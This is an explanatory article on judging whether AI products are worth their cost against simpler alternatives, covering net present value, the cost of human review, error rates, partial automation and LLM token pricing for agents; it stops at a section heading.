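# Business Cases for AI Products: When AI Costs More Than It Is Worth Against Simpler Alternatives

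## What a business case for an AI product must show

A business case is a comparison of expected benefits and costs that a firm uses to justify a purchase or project. Firms have long made them for machines, buildings and software, and the same theory applies to artificial intelligence (AI). But AI requires more care than most purchases because the term covers products that have little in common, and their price and quality keep changing.

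Many firms seem not to weigh the value of AI against its cost. *AI is not exempt from the laws of cost-benefit analysis* (Fisher, 2026) reports a survey of 2,131 senior leaders in which 89 percent claimed value from AI, but only 12 percent said they consistently weighed that value against its cost. These figures warrant some caution because KPMG, whose advisory business Fisher runs, conducted the survey and sells help with AI projects.

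### What firms buy, and what they could have instead

Prediction models are the oldest products that vendors sell as AI. A developer trains one on past cases, such as card payments that people have marked as legitimate or fraudulent, and the model gives each new payment a score. Most newer products use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text or code in reply to a request. The UK government (2025) explains in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* that an LLM works out how probable various responses are and returns a likely one. A wrong answer can therefore read as well as a right one, and the same request can produce different answers. Vendors bill LLM use in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so a thousand-word document is about 1,300 tokens.

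The simplest LLM product is an assistant, which returns a draft or a summary when an employee types a request. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools (a database search, a payment system) and calling a model repeatedly. Buyers should check what a vendor means by "agent", because usage varies. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, one of the main LLM developers, notes that some customers use the word for systems that run on their own for long periods and others for systems that follow a path a programmer laid down. The guide warns that autonomy brings higher costs and errors that can compound. Vendors also add AI features to software that a firm already uses, as Microsoft did with Copilot in its office programs. The business case for such a feature concerns only the extra fee and what employees do with it.

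AI products compete with conventional software, which follows rules written in advance and gives the same output for the same input. They also compete with statistical models, though the boundary is blurred because one vendor may market a simple regression as AI while another calls it statistics. A firm can also hire someone, pay an outside company to do the work, change the process so that the work is no longer needed, or leave things as they are.

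LLM developers tell customers to consider simpler options. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for work that requires judgement about exceptions, follows rules that have become too unwieldy to maintain, or relies heavily on free text. Otherwise, it says, "a deterministic solution may suffice", meaning conventional software. Anthropic advises customers to find the simplest solution possible and adds that this may mean not building an agent at all. Both companies earn money from LLM use, so this advice is more persuasive coming from them than from a rival.

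### Three questions

A business case for an AI product must show that the product works, that it is worth more than it costs, and that it is worth more than the next-best alternative, which is the best option the firm would have if it did not buy the product. People tend to confuse these claims, but showing that one is true does not necessarily establish the others.

Vendors' demonstrations address whether a product works, but a good score can be misleading even on that question. The UK government separates model metrics, which measure how well the technology performs, from service metrics, which measure whether the service meets users' needs and business goals. In its example, an algorithm is very accurate, but the service fails because users misread the output or don't trust it enough to use it.

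To find out whether an AI product is worth more than it costs, a firm compares it with carrying on as before. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), Britain's manual for appraising public spending, calls this baseline "business as usual" and says that it does not mean doing nothing, because people go on pursuing their aims with the budgets they have. If a proposal overstates the costs of the present arrangement, any change will look better than it is. For example, if a department was about to clear its backlog anyway, a business case that assumes the backlog will last for five years wrongly counts clearing it as a benefit of the AI product.

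A business case must compare an AI product with the next-best alternative because a firm usually needs only one solution to a problem. Finance textbooks call projects mutually exclusive when accepting one rules out the others. University of Queensland's *Capital Budgeting Methods* illustrates this with two imagined smartphones, of which Samsung can launch only one. The first would add about $95,000 to the company's value and the second about $302,000, so choosing the first would cost the company about $207,000 even though it is profitable. OpenStax's *Describe Capital Investment Decisions and How They Are Applied* explains that management accountants similarly separate screening decisions, which weed out bad options, from preference decisions, which rank the rest. An AI product that beats business as usual has passed the screening, but the firm still has to rank it against the other options.

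For example, a firm might spend $100,000 a year on clerks who check employees' expense claims. An AI product that reads receipts and the notes attached to them would cost $40,000 a year and cut spending on clerks by $70,000. Alternatively, employees could enter an amount and a category on a rule-based form that approves any claim under a set limit. The form would cost $10,000 a year and cut spending on clerks by $60,000.

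| Option | Yearly cost of the tool | Clerks' cost that remains | Total | Net gain over no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| AI product | $40,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Rule-based form | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The AI product works, and it does more of the job than the form does. A salesperson could truthfully say that it beats making no change by $30,000 a year, a 75 percent return on its price. But it is worth $20,000 a year less than the form. Any competent fix would capture most of the saving. Compared with the form, the AI product saves another $10,000 in clerks' cost but adds $30,000 in fees.

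The ranking uses net gain in dollars because a percentage return can favor the wrong option. A $1,000 fix that saved $11,000 would have a net gain of $10,000, ten times its price. But if the firm could choose only one option, it would gain less from that fix than from either tool.

HM Treasury also recommends working out how far an assumption would have to move before the decision changed. Here the AI product and the form are equally worthwhile if the product's price falls to $20,000, if the product removes $90,000 of the clerks' cost, or if the form removes only $40,000. The last is plausible in a firm with many unusual claims that no rule anticipates. AI products improve and their prices change, so a firm that rejects one on these figures has reason to repeat the calculation before long.

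The firm can also combine the options. Suppose it installs the form and sends only the remaining claims to an AI product that charges by usage instead of a flat fee per user. If that costs $8,000 and removes another $15,000 of clerks' cost, the net gain rises from $50,000 to $57,000. A shortlist of only "AI" and "no AI" would miss this combination. HM Treasury suggests about five options, including business as usual and a "do minimum" that just meets the objective. The purpose of the "do minimum" is to expose "gold plating", features that add cost without a worthwhile improvement.

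Economic research on automation can also leave out simpler alternatives, such as a form. In the model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a firm either adopts the AI system or keeps paying for labour. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) likewise has firms choose the cheaper of human work and an AI-assisted method, though it counts retries and the human time spent checking output as part of the AI's cost. This simplification is sensible for a study of jobs but too narrow for a purchasing decision, which should also compare the AI with simpler tools.

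*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of comparison matters. The researchers ran GLM 5.2, an LLM from the company Z.ai, on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. Where its output was at least as good as an expert's, they valued it at the wages for the time the expert had taken, and they subtracted the cost of running the model. The net value averaged $72.27 a task when the experts had worked without AI. It fell by 70 percent, to roughly $22, when the same AI runs were compared with the work of experts who had used AI. Those experts took about 23 percent less time, and GLM 5.2 equalled or beat their work only about half as often as it did the work done without AI. The dollar figures are probably less reliable than the size of the drop, because another AI model judged the work (it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons) and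 the calculation leaves out the cost of having a person check the output.

The next-best alternative also differs from firm to firm. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper on when organisations should replace staff with AI, concludes that the same technology can be worth its cost in one organisation but not in another with similar tasks. A vendor's case study from a company that was retyping paper claims is weak evidence that the product would be worth buying for a company that already has a decent online claims form.

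### Costs and gains over several years

The expense-claims example treats every year alike, and real purchases rarely oblige. Total cost of ownership is the sum of all costs over the whole time that a firm owns or uses something, as Multnomah County's *Using Total Cost of Ownership and Life Cycle Costing* defines it. The payback period is the number of years a project takes to earn back its initial cost. Net present value (NPV) is what a project's future net cash flows are worth today, minus its initial cost:

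$$NPV = -CF_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{CF_n}{(1+r)^n}$$

Here $CF_0$ is the initial cost, $CF_n$ is the net cash flow in year $n$, and $N$ is the number of years the project lasts. The discount rate $r$ is the yearly return the firm could earn on the money elsewhere at similar risk. A positive NPV means the project earns more than that return. If the firm can choose only one of several projects, it should take the one with the highest NPV.

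Total cost of ownership includes costs that the price list leaves out. The checklist in Chico State's *Calculating Total Cost of Ownership (TCO)*, written for a university's software purchases, covers licences, implementation, staff training, renewals, support, administrators' time and the cost of moving the data out when the contract ends. Gartner, the analyst firm that popularised the idea in the 1980s, also counts downtime and productivity lost during training, according to ITPro's *What is total cost of ownership (TCO)?*. For an AI product, the total also includes the time people spend checking its output.

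Some of these costs are fixed, meaning a firm pays them once however many tasks it runs, and they can outweigh the product's yearly gains. Suppose the AI product for expense claims costs $80,000 to connect to the payroll system and then yields its net gain of $30,000 a year for three years. The payback period is two years and eight months, so a firm that accepts anything under three years would go ahead. But at a discount rate of 10 percent, the three yearly gains are worth about $27,300, $24,800 and $22,500 today, or $74,600 in total. The NPV is therefore about minus $5,400, which makes the product a worse choice than even making no change.

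Payback misled the firm here because it counts a dollar in the third year the same as a dollar today. It can also make a good project look bad, because it ignores everything after the cut-off date. An AI product that takes a year to become useful and then pays well for five could fail the test despite being worth funding.

Suppose the firm has gone ahead with the AI product anyway and spent the $80,000. Under HM Treasury's rule, it should leave that sunk cost out of any later decision. The form would still gain the firm $20,000 a year more than the AI product. Over three years, at the same discount rate, that is worth about $49,700 today, so the firm should switch if building the form and leaving the AI contract would together cost less than that.

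### Benefits other than lower costs

So far the only benefit counted has been lower spending on clerks. Firms also buy AI to sell more, do better work, answer faster or offer something they could not offer before. Fisher says that AI's most powerful effect is better outcomes and that cost-cutting is secondary. A business case should count these benefits on the same terms as savings, because a dollar of extra profit is worth as much as a dollar of cost avoided. In the expense-claims example, another $20,000 a year in benefits would make the AI product worth as much as the form.

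Benefits other than cost savings are harder to measure. A saving can be compared with a known cost, but extra revenue has to be separated from sales that would have happened anyway, and only the profit on it counts. Better quality has to be measured and then given a monetary value. Speed is worth something when somebody is waiting for the result. If a firm reimburses expenses once a month, the employee gets the money on the same day whether the claim is checked in ten seconds or a week. A new product has no earlier figures to compare with.

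The value of prevention is hard to measure because success means that nothing happens. Fisher argues that firms overlook it, giving fraud and security as examples. That seems right, and a firm that counted only savings would undervalue a good fraud model. But Fisher also says in the same article that a firm should compare the return on AI with the return on any other approach to the same outcome. If only AI can do the job, the next-best alternative may be to change nothing, and a comparison with business as usual is enough. Otherwise, only the difference between the two returns counts. The form also speeds up expense claims, for example, so the AI product gets credit only for being faster than the form.

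HM Treasury expresses a benefit in money where possible, in some other number where not, and in words as a last resort. It also separates benefits that change what an organisation spends or receives from those that have a monetary value but change neither. An hour saved may belong to either group, depending on what the employee does with it. The Treasury also tells officials to correct for optimism bias, the proven tendency of appraisals to be too hopeful, by raising their estimates of costs and delays and lowering those of benefits. A firm should apply this correction to every option, including the $10,000 form as well as the AI product, because in-house software projects also overrun.

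When a firm can't measure a benefit, it can calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify choosing AI over the simpler alternative. In the expense-claims case, AI would have to be worth $20,000 a year more than the form. A finance director may have no idea what happier employees are worth and still be fairly sure that slightly quicker reimbursement isn't worth that much.

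## When AI is cheaper than a person for the same result

Where no simpler tool can do a job, the next-best alternative to an AI product is often the person who does the job now. An LLM can produce a draft for a few cents or dollars, while an hour of skilled work costs far more. But the draft may need retries, checking and correction before it is an acceptable result, meaning one good enough for the firm to use. People do much of that work, so their wages belong in the cost of the AI.

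### The cost rule

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* puts this into a formula. Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, who wrote it, both work at micro1, an AI company, so their forecasts about jobs deserve some caution. The cost rule itself is plain accounting. For a task that takes a person one hour, a firm should use AI when

$$\frac{pk}{\gamma} + wv \le w$$

The right-hand side is the cost of doing the task by hand, which is one hour at the wage $w$. On the left, $p$ is the price of a unit of computing, $k$ is the amount of computing the task requires, including failed attempts, and $\gamma$ is the efficiency of the AI, so doubling $\gamma$ halves the computing cost. Someone spends $v$ hours reviewing and correcting for each acceptable result, so the review cost is $wv$.

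Subtracting $wv$ from both sides leaves $pk/\gamma \le (1-v)w$, and solving for $k$ gives a cutoff:

$$k^* = \frac{\gamma(1-v)w}{p}$$

AI is cheaper for every task that requires no more computing than $k^*$. Higher wages, better AI and cheaper computing raise this cutoff, so more tasks qualify, while longer review time lowers it. When $v$ reaches 1, checking takes as long as doing the task, and even free computing would not make AI worthwhile.

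Suppose a task takes a person an hour and costs $40. With AI, it takes $4 of computing and 15 minutes of review, which costs $10, so an acceptable result costs $14. The firm saves $26 if it can use the time this frees. AI stays cheaper until review takes 54 minutes, when review costs $36 and the total reaches $40. Most of the $14 is review, and cutting review by six minutes would save as much as eliminating the computing cost.

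A cheaper model can raise the total cost. If a model cost $1 a task but its mistakes lengthened review to 24 minutes, an acceptable result would cost $17. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on what agents cost and achieve, also warns that a cheaper run can increase total spending when rework rises.

The rule assumes that review is paid at the same wage as the task. This understates the cost of AI when senior staff check work that junior staff would otherwise do. If the reviewer earns $100 an hour, the same 15 minutes of review costs $25, the total rises to $29, and AI breaks even at about 22 minutes of review. But if a senior person already checks the junior's work, the firm should add that cost to the human side too.

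Computing bills for agents are no longer trivial. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at $7.09 per coding task at maximum effort. Failed attempts can add a lot to the bill. *AutoDataBench* (2026) compares five agents at writing training tasks for language models, and includes the money spent on rejected tasks in the cost of the usable ones. A usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69. Two of the agents had almost the same quality score (0.184 and 0.177), yet one cost 2.3 times as much as the other.

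The savings per task also have to cover fixed costs. If integration, testing and training cost $130,000 and each task saves $26, the firm breaks even after 5,000 tasks. A firm with 20,000 such tasks a year recovers the cost in three months. Before discounting, a firm with 1,000 a year takes five years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those five yearly savings of $26,000 are worth about $98,600 today, so the firm would need about 1,320 tasks a year to break even in five years.

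### What review does to a large cost advantage

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) priced professional work done with AI, including retries and review. They collected tasks from experts in 44 occupations and costed 220 of them. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task by hand, at an average cost of $361. Reviewing a model's attempt took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. An attempt by GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cost about 76 cents, which is 474 times cheaper than the expert if nobody reviews the output.

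Now suppose the expert tries the model once, reviews the attempt, and does the whole task by hand if the attempt isn't good enough. The expected cost is

$$C = M + R + (1-s)H$$

where $M$ is the cost of the attempt, $R$ the cost of review, $H$ the cost by hand and $s$ the share of attempts that are good enough. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's 39 percent of the time, and the researchers used that figure for $s$. The cost comes to $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. If the expert instead keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, it takes $1/s$ attempts on average, and the cost is $(M+R)/s$, or about $222. The table shows how many times cheaper than an unaided expert each model was.

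| Model | Share of attempts that beat the expert | Computing only | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o had the lowest computing cost but made the work more expensive. A single try saves money only when $M + R$ is less than $sH$, which with these figures requires about 24 percent of attempts to succeed. Retrying GPT-4o after each failure nearly doubled the cost of the task, because every failure used another $86 of an expert's time.

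These figures probably understate what AI could save. An attempt counted as a failure unless it beat the expert's own work. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing attempts, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If 80 percent of attempts were usable, a single try would be about 2.3 times cheaper than working by hand. The $86 may also be too high, since the graders ranked unlabelled pieces of work and wrote detailed justifications, which takes longer than an ordinary check. The calculation also omits any review of the human's work, and GPT-5 is more than a year old. However, Patwardhan and colleagues left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures.

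A better model's output still has to be reviewed, though. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even if every GPT-5 attempt had been perfect, the work would have gone at most 3.6 times faster, because a person would still have spent 109 minutes reading each one. By the same calculation, the cost advantage would have been at most about 4.2 times. A firm can exceed these limits only by making review quicker or by not reviewing everything.

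When AI can match a person's result, the saving may be enormous. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates the cost of ranking research proposals at the Spallation Neutron Source, an American laboratory where scientists compete for time on the instruments. Human review cost $54.90 per proposal. The LLM compared proposals in pairs, at $0.0046 per comparison. Ranking 70 proposals takes 2,415 comparisons and costs about $11, against roughly $3,800 for human review. For the usual range of 30 to 70 proposals, the LLM cost between 0.12 and 0.29 percent as much as human review. These LLM costs cover only computing, and the laboratory would save nothing if experts still read every proposal to check the ranking.

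### Errors that nobody catches

Reviewers miss some errors. Suppose 2 percent of the AI-assisted tasks in the $40 example go out with an unnoticed error, and each error later costs $500. That adds an average of $10 per task and raises the cost of using AI from $14 to $24.

People make errors too, so the firm has to count the cost of errors on both sides. If employees working by hand let an error through in 1 percent of tasks, their cost per task rises from $40 to $45 and AI saves $21. If they make as many errors as the AI-assisted process, AI saves $26 again. The full $10 error cost counts against AI only if the employees never make a mistake, in which case the firm needs 8,125 tasks to recover its $130,000.

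The rule in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* assumes that the AI and the employee deliver the same accepted output, so it has no term for a difference in their errors. A firm that has never measured its employees' errors cannot tell whether that assumption is true. It may compare the AI with a perfect employee, or assume that the AI is as careful as a real employee.

Lijo proposes getting around part of the problem by calculating how much an error would have to cost to reverse the decision. This is the saving per task divided by the extra errors per task. In the example, it is $26 / 0.02 = $1,300 if the employees make no errors, so AI saves money as long as an error costs less than that. Lijo applies the method to a trial in which consultants used GPT-4 on a problem chosen to be just beyond its abilities. One group with the model took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60 percent of its answers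 were right, compared with 84.5 percent without AI. The model was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix, which seems optimistic for consulting work.

The firm also has to decide how long a reviewer should look. In Lijo's model, an error takes $m$ minutes to find on average, and the chance of missing it shrinks exponentially as the reviewer goes on looking. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it can be expected to prevent more than a minute of trouble later. The reviewer should therefore stop when the share of drafts that would still go out with an error has fallen to

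$$q^* = \frac{m}{c - R}$$

Let $c$ be the time lost later to an undetected error and $R$ the time it takes to repair one now, both in minutes. With $m = 5$, $c = 600$ and $R = 10$, the threshold is 0.85 percent. If 10 percent of the AI's drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If 1 percent do, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, 0.85 percent of the finished work is wrong. A better model makes the work faster but no more accurate until its own error rate drops below the threshold, and from then on checking takes more time than it saves. The exact result depends on the exponential pattern, and with other patterns the share of errors drifts somewhat, but it generally makes sense for people to check less when they expect fewer errors.

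An AI product doesn't come with a stated error rate, but a firm can put an upper limit on the rate by auditing drafts. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $q$, the firm needs to audit about $3/q$ drafts and find no errors. That means about 150 drafts for a limit of 2 percent and 352 for a limit of 0.85 percent, the rate below which checking costs more than it saves. The audited drafts also have to come from the kind of task the firm will give the AI.

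A wrong guess about the error rate can waste more time than it saves. Lijo had one AI model check short financial briefs, 30 percent of which contained a planted wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When the instructions gave a rate of 3 percent, the reviewer usually checked nothing, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out wrong. Based on the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The test used 40 briefs and an AI reviewer, so it is weak evidence about human reviewers.

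The same study also gives good reason to leave out review. The model that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts, which puts its error rate below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A full check was worth its cost only if the error rate was above 4.5 percent. Having a stronger model review the drafts brought no improvement and cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone.

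*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms will skip checks even when they shouldn't. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but checking depends on scarce experts and sometimes on waiting for results, so AI can produce a growing amount of work that is too expensive to check. The argument is theoretical, but the $40 task shows why a manager might be tempted to skip review. Review accounts for $10 of the $14 cost, so dropping it appears to save 71 percent, but the cost of the missed errors shows up later, perhaps in another department's budget.

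### How much of the task to automate

Having AI do part of a task and people do the rest can be cheaper than giving the whole task to either, but the cost rule doesn't cover this partial automation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, published in March 2026 by Wensu Li and colleagues at MIT, IBM and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, works out when partial automation is the cheapest option. It deals with computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image, and assumes that a firm further trains a general vision model for one task.

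That training has diminishing returns. The researchers trained a vision model in 80 configurations, varying the number of categories it had to tell apart, the number of example images and the size of the model, and also tracked the effect of longer training. More images, larger models and longer training each reduced the error, but by less and less. They estimate that for a task with 500 categories, each halving of the part of the error that comes from having too few images takes nearly five times as many images, so the cost of improving accuracy rises steeply as the model nears perfection.

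The next step is to convert accuracy into labour saved. The study does this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice among $n$ equally likely categories has an entropy of $\ln n$ before anyone looks at the image. The AI reduces it to $H_{AI}$, and a person then reduces it to $H_{req}$, the level that corresponds to a worker's usual error rate. The share of the visual work that the AI takes over is

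$$r = \min\left(\frac{H_{task} - H_{AI}}{H_{task} - H_{req}},\ 1\right)$$

with $H_{task}$ as the entropy at the start. Take a biologist who has to identify an animal as one of 500 species, so that $H_{task}$ is about 6.2. If the usual standard leaves an entropy of 0.2 and the AI gets down to 1.7, then $r$ is 4.5/6.0, or 75 percent. The AI has in effect produced a shortlist of five or six species, and the biologist picks one.

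The justification is psychological research, going back to the 1950s, which found that people's reaction times rose in proportion to the entropy of the choice they faced. This is a clever way to connect accuracy to wages, but I would not rely on it much for longer tasks.

The formula assumes that the biologist can start where the AI stopped. If the biologist has to study the whole photograph again before trusting the shortlist, the AI saves less than 75 percent, because the formula doesn't account for the time that review takes.

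The firm picks the accuracy $a$ that makes its total cost as low as possible:

$$C(a) = [1 - \delta\, r(a)]\,L + K(a)$$

$L$ is the cost of doing the task entirely by hand, $\delta$ is the share of the task that is visual, and $K(a)$ is the cost of building and running a system with accuracy $a$. An invented example shows how the answer depends on size. The task is entirely visual ($\delta = 1$), and the last three columns give the net saving over the life of the system.

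| Share of the work the AI does | Cost of the system | Small firm ($100,000 of labour) | Large firm ($1 million) | Ten large firms sharing ($10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200,000 | −$150,000 | $300,000 | $4.8 million |
| 80% | $300,000 | −$220,000 | $500,000 | $7.7 million |
| 95% | $500,000 | −$405,000 | $450,000 | $9.0 million |
| 100% | $900,000 | −$800,000 | $100,000 | $9.1 million |

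For the large firm, each percentage point of automation saves $10,000. Going from 80 to 95 percent costs more than $13,000 a point, so the firm should stop at 80 and have people do the rest. The small firm loses money at every level of automation, so it should automate nothing. If ten large firms share one system, each point saves them $100,000 in total, so even the last five points are worth their cost of $80,000 each.

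To apply this to the American economy, Li and colleagues took 420 visual tasks from a government database of occupations. In July and November 2023, they asked 3,778 people how often workers doing a task make mistakes and how often someone guessing blindfolded would. The human error rates are therefore based on recollections, with an average of about ten answers per task. GPT-4o estimated how many categories each task involves and how much of it is visual, and five researchers checked its answers.

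*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* finds that 10.8 percent of this visual work, measured by pay, is worth automating if every firm builds its own systems. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, and the savings would come from a few very large ones.

The main obstacle is a fixed cost of about $3.5 million per system, which pays for engineers to build it and maintain it for five years. At the study's discount rate of 5 percent, a firm would have to save roughly $800,000 a year in labour to cover that cost. The $3.5 million estimate is based on a single IBM project, which forecast demand and did not involve images, and is adjusted for wage growth since 2018. If the actual cost were much lower, automation would be worthwhile for many more firms.

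### One system for many firms

If all the firms in a narrow industry group share one system for each task, the share of visual work worth automating rises from 10.8 to 96.7 percent. If the whole economy shares, it reaches 99.6 percent, and full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of that. The study's conclusion that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome therefore holds mainly for firms that build their own systems.

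Some tasks remain hard to automate even with sharing. At the industry-group level, automation could take over about 24 percent of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation, because their visual tasks involve few categories. Zoologists spend about 13 percent of their time on tasks with 250 or more categories, and automation replaces less than half of that time, only through partial automation.

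The sharing figures are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that one system suits every firm with the same task and that the firms pay only the cost of developing and running it. In practice, a vendor also wants a profit, and each customer still has to connect the product to its own cameras and records. Even at the upper limit, this work accounts for less than 4 percent of all American pay.

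*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from much the same team, gave a higher figure for firms acting alone. It estimated that 23 percent of work exposed to computer vision, measured by pay, was worth automating. Fortune (2024) quoted the researchers as saying that large upfront costs kept the rest from being worthwhile. MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor–For Now* (2024) described the 23 percent as a quarter of "potential tasks–and jobs", but the figure covers only pay for visual work.

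The 2026 study reuses the earlier task list and much of its cost framework, but it doesn't reconcile its figure of 11 percent with the earlier 23 percent. The earlier study counted tasks that were worth automating, while the later one counts only the part of the work that the AI replaces. The later study also uses new training experiments, new survey data on accuracy, and updated wages and engineering costs. Partial automation brings in some tasks that would not justify a complete system, so it can't by itself explain why the figure halved. Until the two results are reconciled, the drop isn't good evidence that AI has become less worthwhile.

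Li and colleagues say that their framework applies equally to LLMs. The diminishing returns probably carry over, but the 11 percent figure does not. A firm that uses an LLM usually rents a system that thousands of others share, so it avoids most of the development cost that rules out automation in the vision study. Its problem is more often reviewing the output, which the vision study leaves out. Drafting a contract also doesn't involve choosing from a fixed list of categories, so there is no obvious $H_{task}$ to start from. A firm would learn more by timing its own reviewers and auditing a few hundred drafts than by borrowing either percentage.

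## What it costs to run an AI product

A firm that rents an LLM avoids most of the cost of developing one, but it pays each time someone uses the model, because every request requires fresh computing. Conventional software costs little more to run as use grows. The rule-based expense form from the earlier example costs about the same whether employees file 1,000 claims a year or 100,000, because each claim uses very little server time. A chat reply from an LLM costs only a cent or two, but a long agent task can cost hundreds or even thousands of times as much, and agents caused much of the trouble that firms had with AI bills in 2026.

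### From a chat reply to an agent task

Vendors charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose an employee's question and the product's standing instructions total 1,500 tokens, and the reply is 500 tokens. The input costs 0.6 cents and the output costs 1 cent, for a total of 1.6 cents.

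The employee doesn't see all of the output. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and vendors charge for it at the output rate. If Opus wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, the same reply would cost 5.6 cents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. A customer who leaves the setting high pays for reasoning that easy questions don't need.

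An agent calls the model again at every step. The model remembers nothing between calls, so the agent's software sends the whole conversation each time. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documents. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so the conversation grows by 2,000. Over $n$ steps, the total input is

$$20{,}000\,n + 2{,}000\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

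For 100 steps this comes to 11.9 million tokens, although the conversation is only 218,000 tokens long at the last step. At Opus prices the input costs $47.60 and the output $1. *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, Oz's guide from the software company Upstash, warns that the bill grows with the square of the session's length. That is roughly right here, because a 200-step task would cost $177.20, or 3.6 times as much.

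With caching, the vendor stores text that the model has processed and charges much less when the agent sends it again. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and 20 cents per million to reuse it. This reduces the cost of the 100-step task to $4.43.

| Claude model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One chat reply | 100-step agent task, no caching | Same task with caching |
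|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.04 cents | $5.05 | $0.66 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 0.8 cents | $24.30 | $2.21 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 1.6 cents | $48.60 | $4.43 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 3.2 cents | $97.20 | $6.52 |

Haiku's prices rise fivefold once a request passes 100,000 tokens, and this increase accounts for most of its cost in the agent task. OpenAI also charges more for long requests. In its September 2026 price list, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 for input and $50 for output, rising to $20 and $75 for long contexts.

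The table probably makes the cheaper models look like better value than they are, because it uses the same number of steps for every model. It also leaves out retries and the time people spend checking the output.

In Anthropic's own worked example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 costs far less, at 58 cents, or 43 cents with caching. But the example is based on 50,000 input tokens in total, which the agent above would exceed on its third step. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $7.09 per coding task for GPT-6 Astra, which is a safer figure to plan with.

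### Why bills rise while prices fall

The price of a given capability has fallen quickly. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5 is better and costs 73 percent less. OpenAI charges half as much for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Constantin wrote in *Tokenminimizing* (June 2026) that agents had tripled companies' AI bills even as token prices collapsed.

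A bill can rise while token prices fall, because it is the number of tasks times the tokens per task times the price per token. A chat reply like the one above would cost 6 cents on Opus 4.1. If the firm moved to Opus 5.5 and gave the employee the 100-step agent instead, each token would be much cheaper, but each task would cost $4.43, or 74 times as much. The agent also does far more work, and the firm has to judge whether that work is worth the extra money.

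More people using AI has the same effect. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain said that clients' token costs had been doubling "almost every other month" (*AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending*, Associated Press via ABC News, July 2026). In Wang's example, a company that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers has a monthly bill of $4 million that no manager had planned for.

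The best current data on what firms pay for AI come from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and sees what its customers buy. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports a sample of more than 85,000 American businesses. The sample is not random, because all of the businesses are Ramp customers. Ramp also sells tools for controlling AI spending, so it stands to gain when businesses worry about their AI bills.

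*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ramp's average price per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in early September. Vendors cut prices and customers moved to cheaper models. Caching probably matters too, since the cached Opus task above averages 37 cents per million tokens.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the average price per token fell another 21 percent in the month to November. Spending still rose 1.65 percent in October. If the two figures cover the same purchases, firms used about 29 percent more tokens.

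Employees also tend to choose the newest and strongest model whatever the task. Wang complained of people using Opus to write emails. The habit seems to have weakened over the summer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that businesses adopted Claude Fable more slowly than expected, and Roytburg reports that the leading models' share of use fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. But those models still accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October, slightly more than the month before. Even Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page recommends starting with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

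### The tokenmaxxing episode

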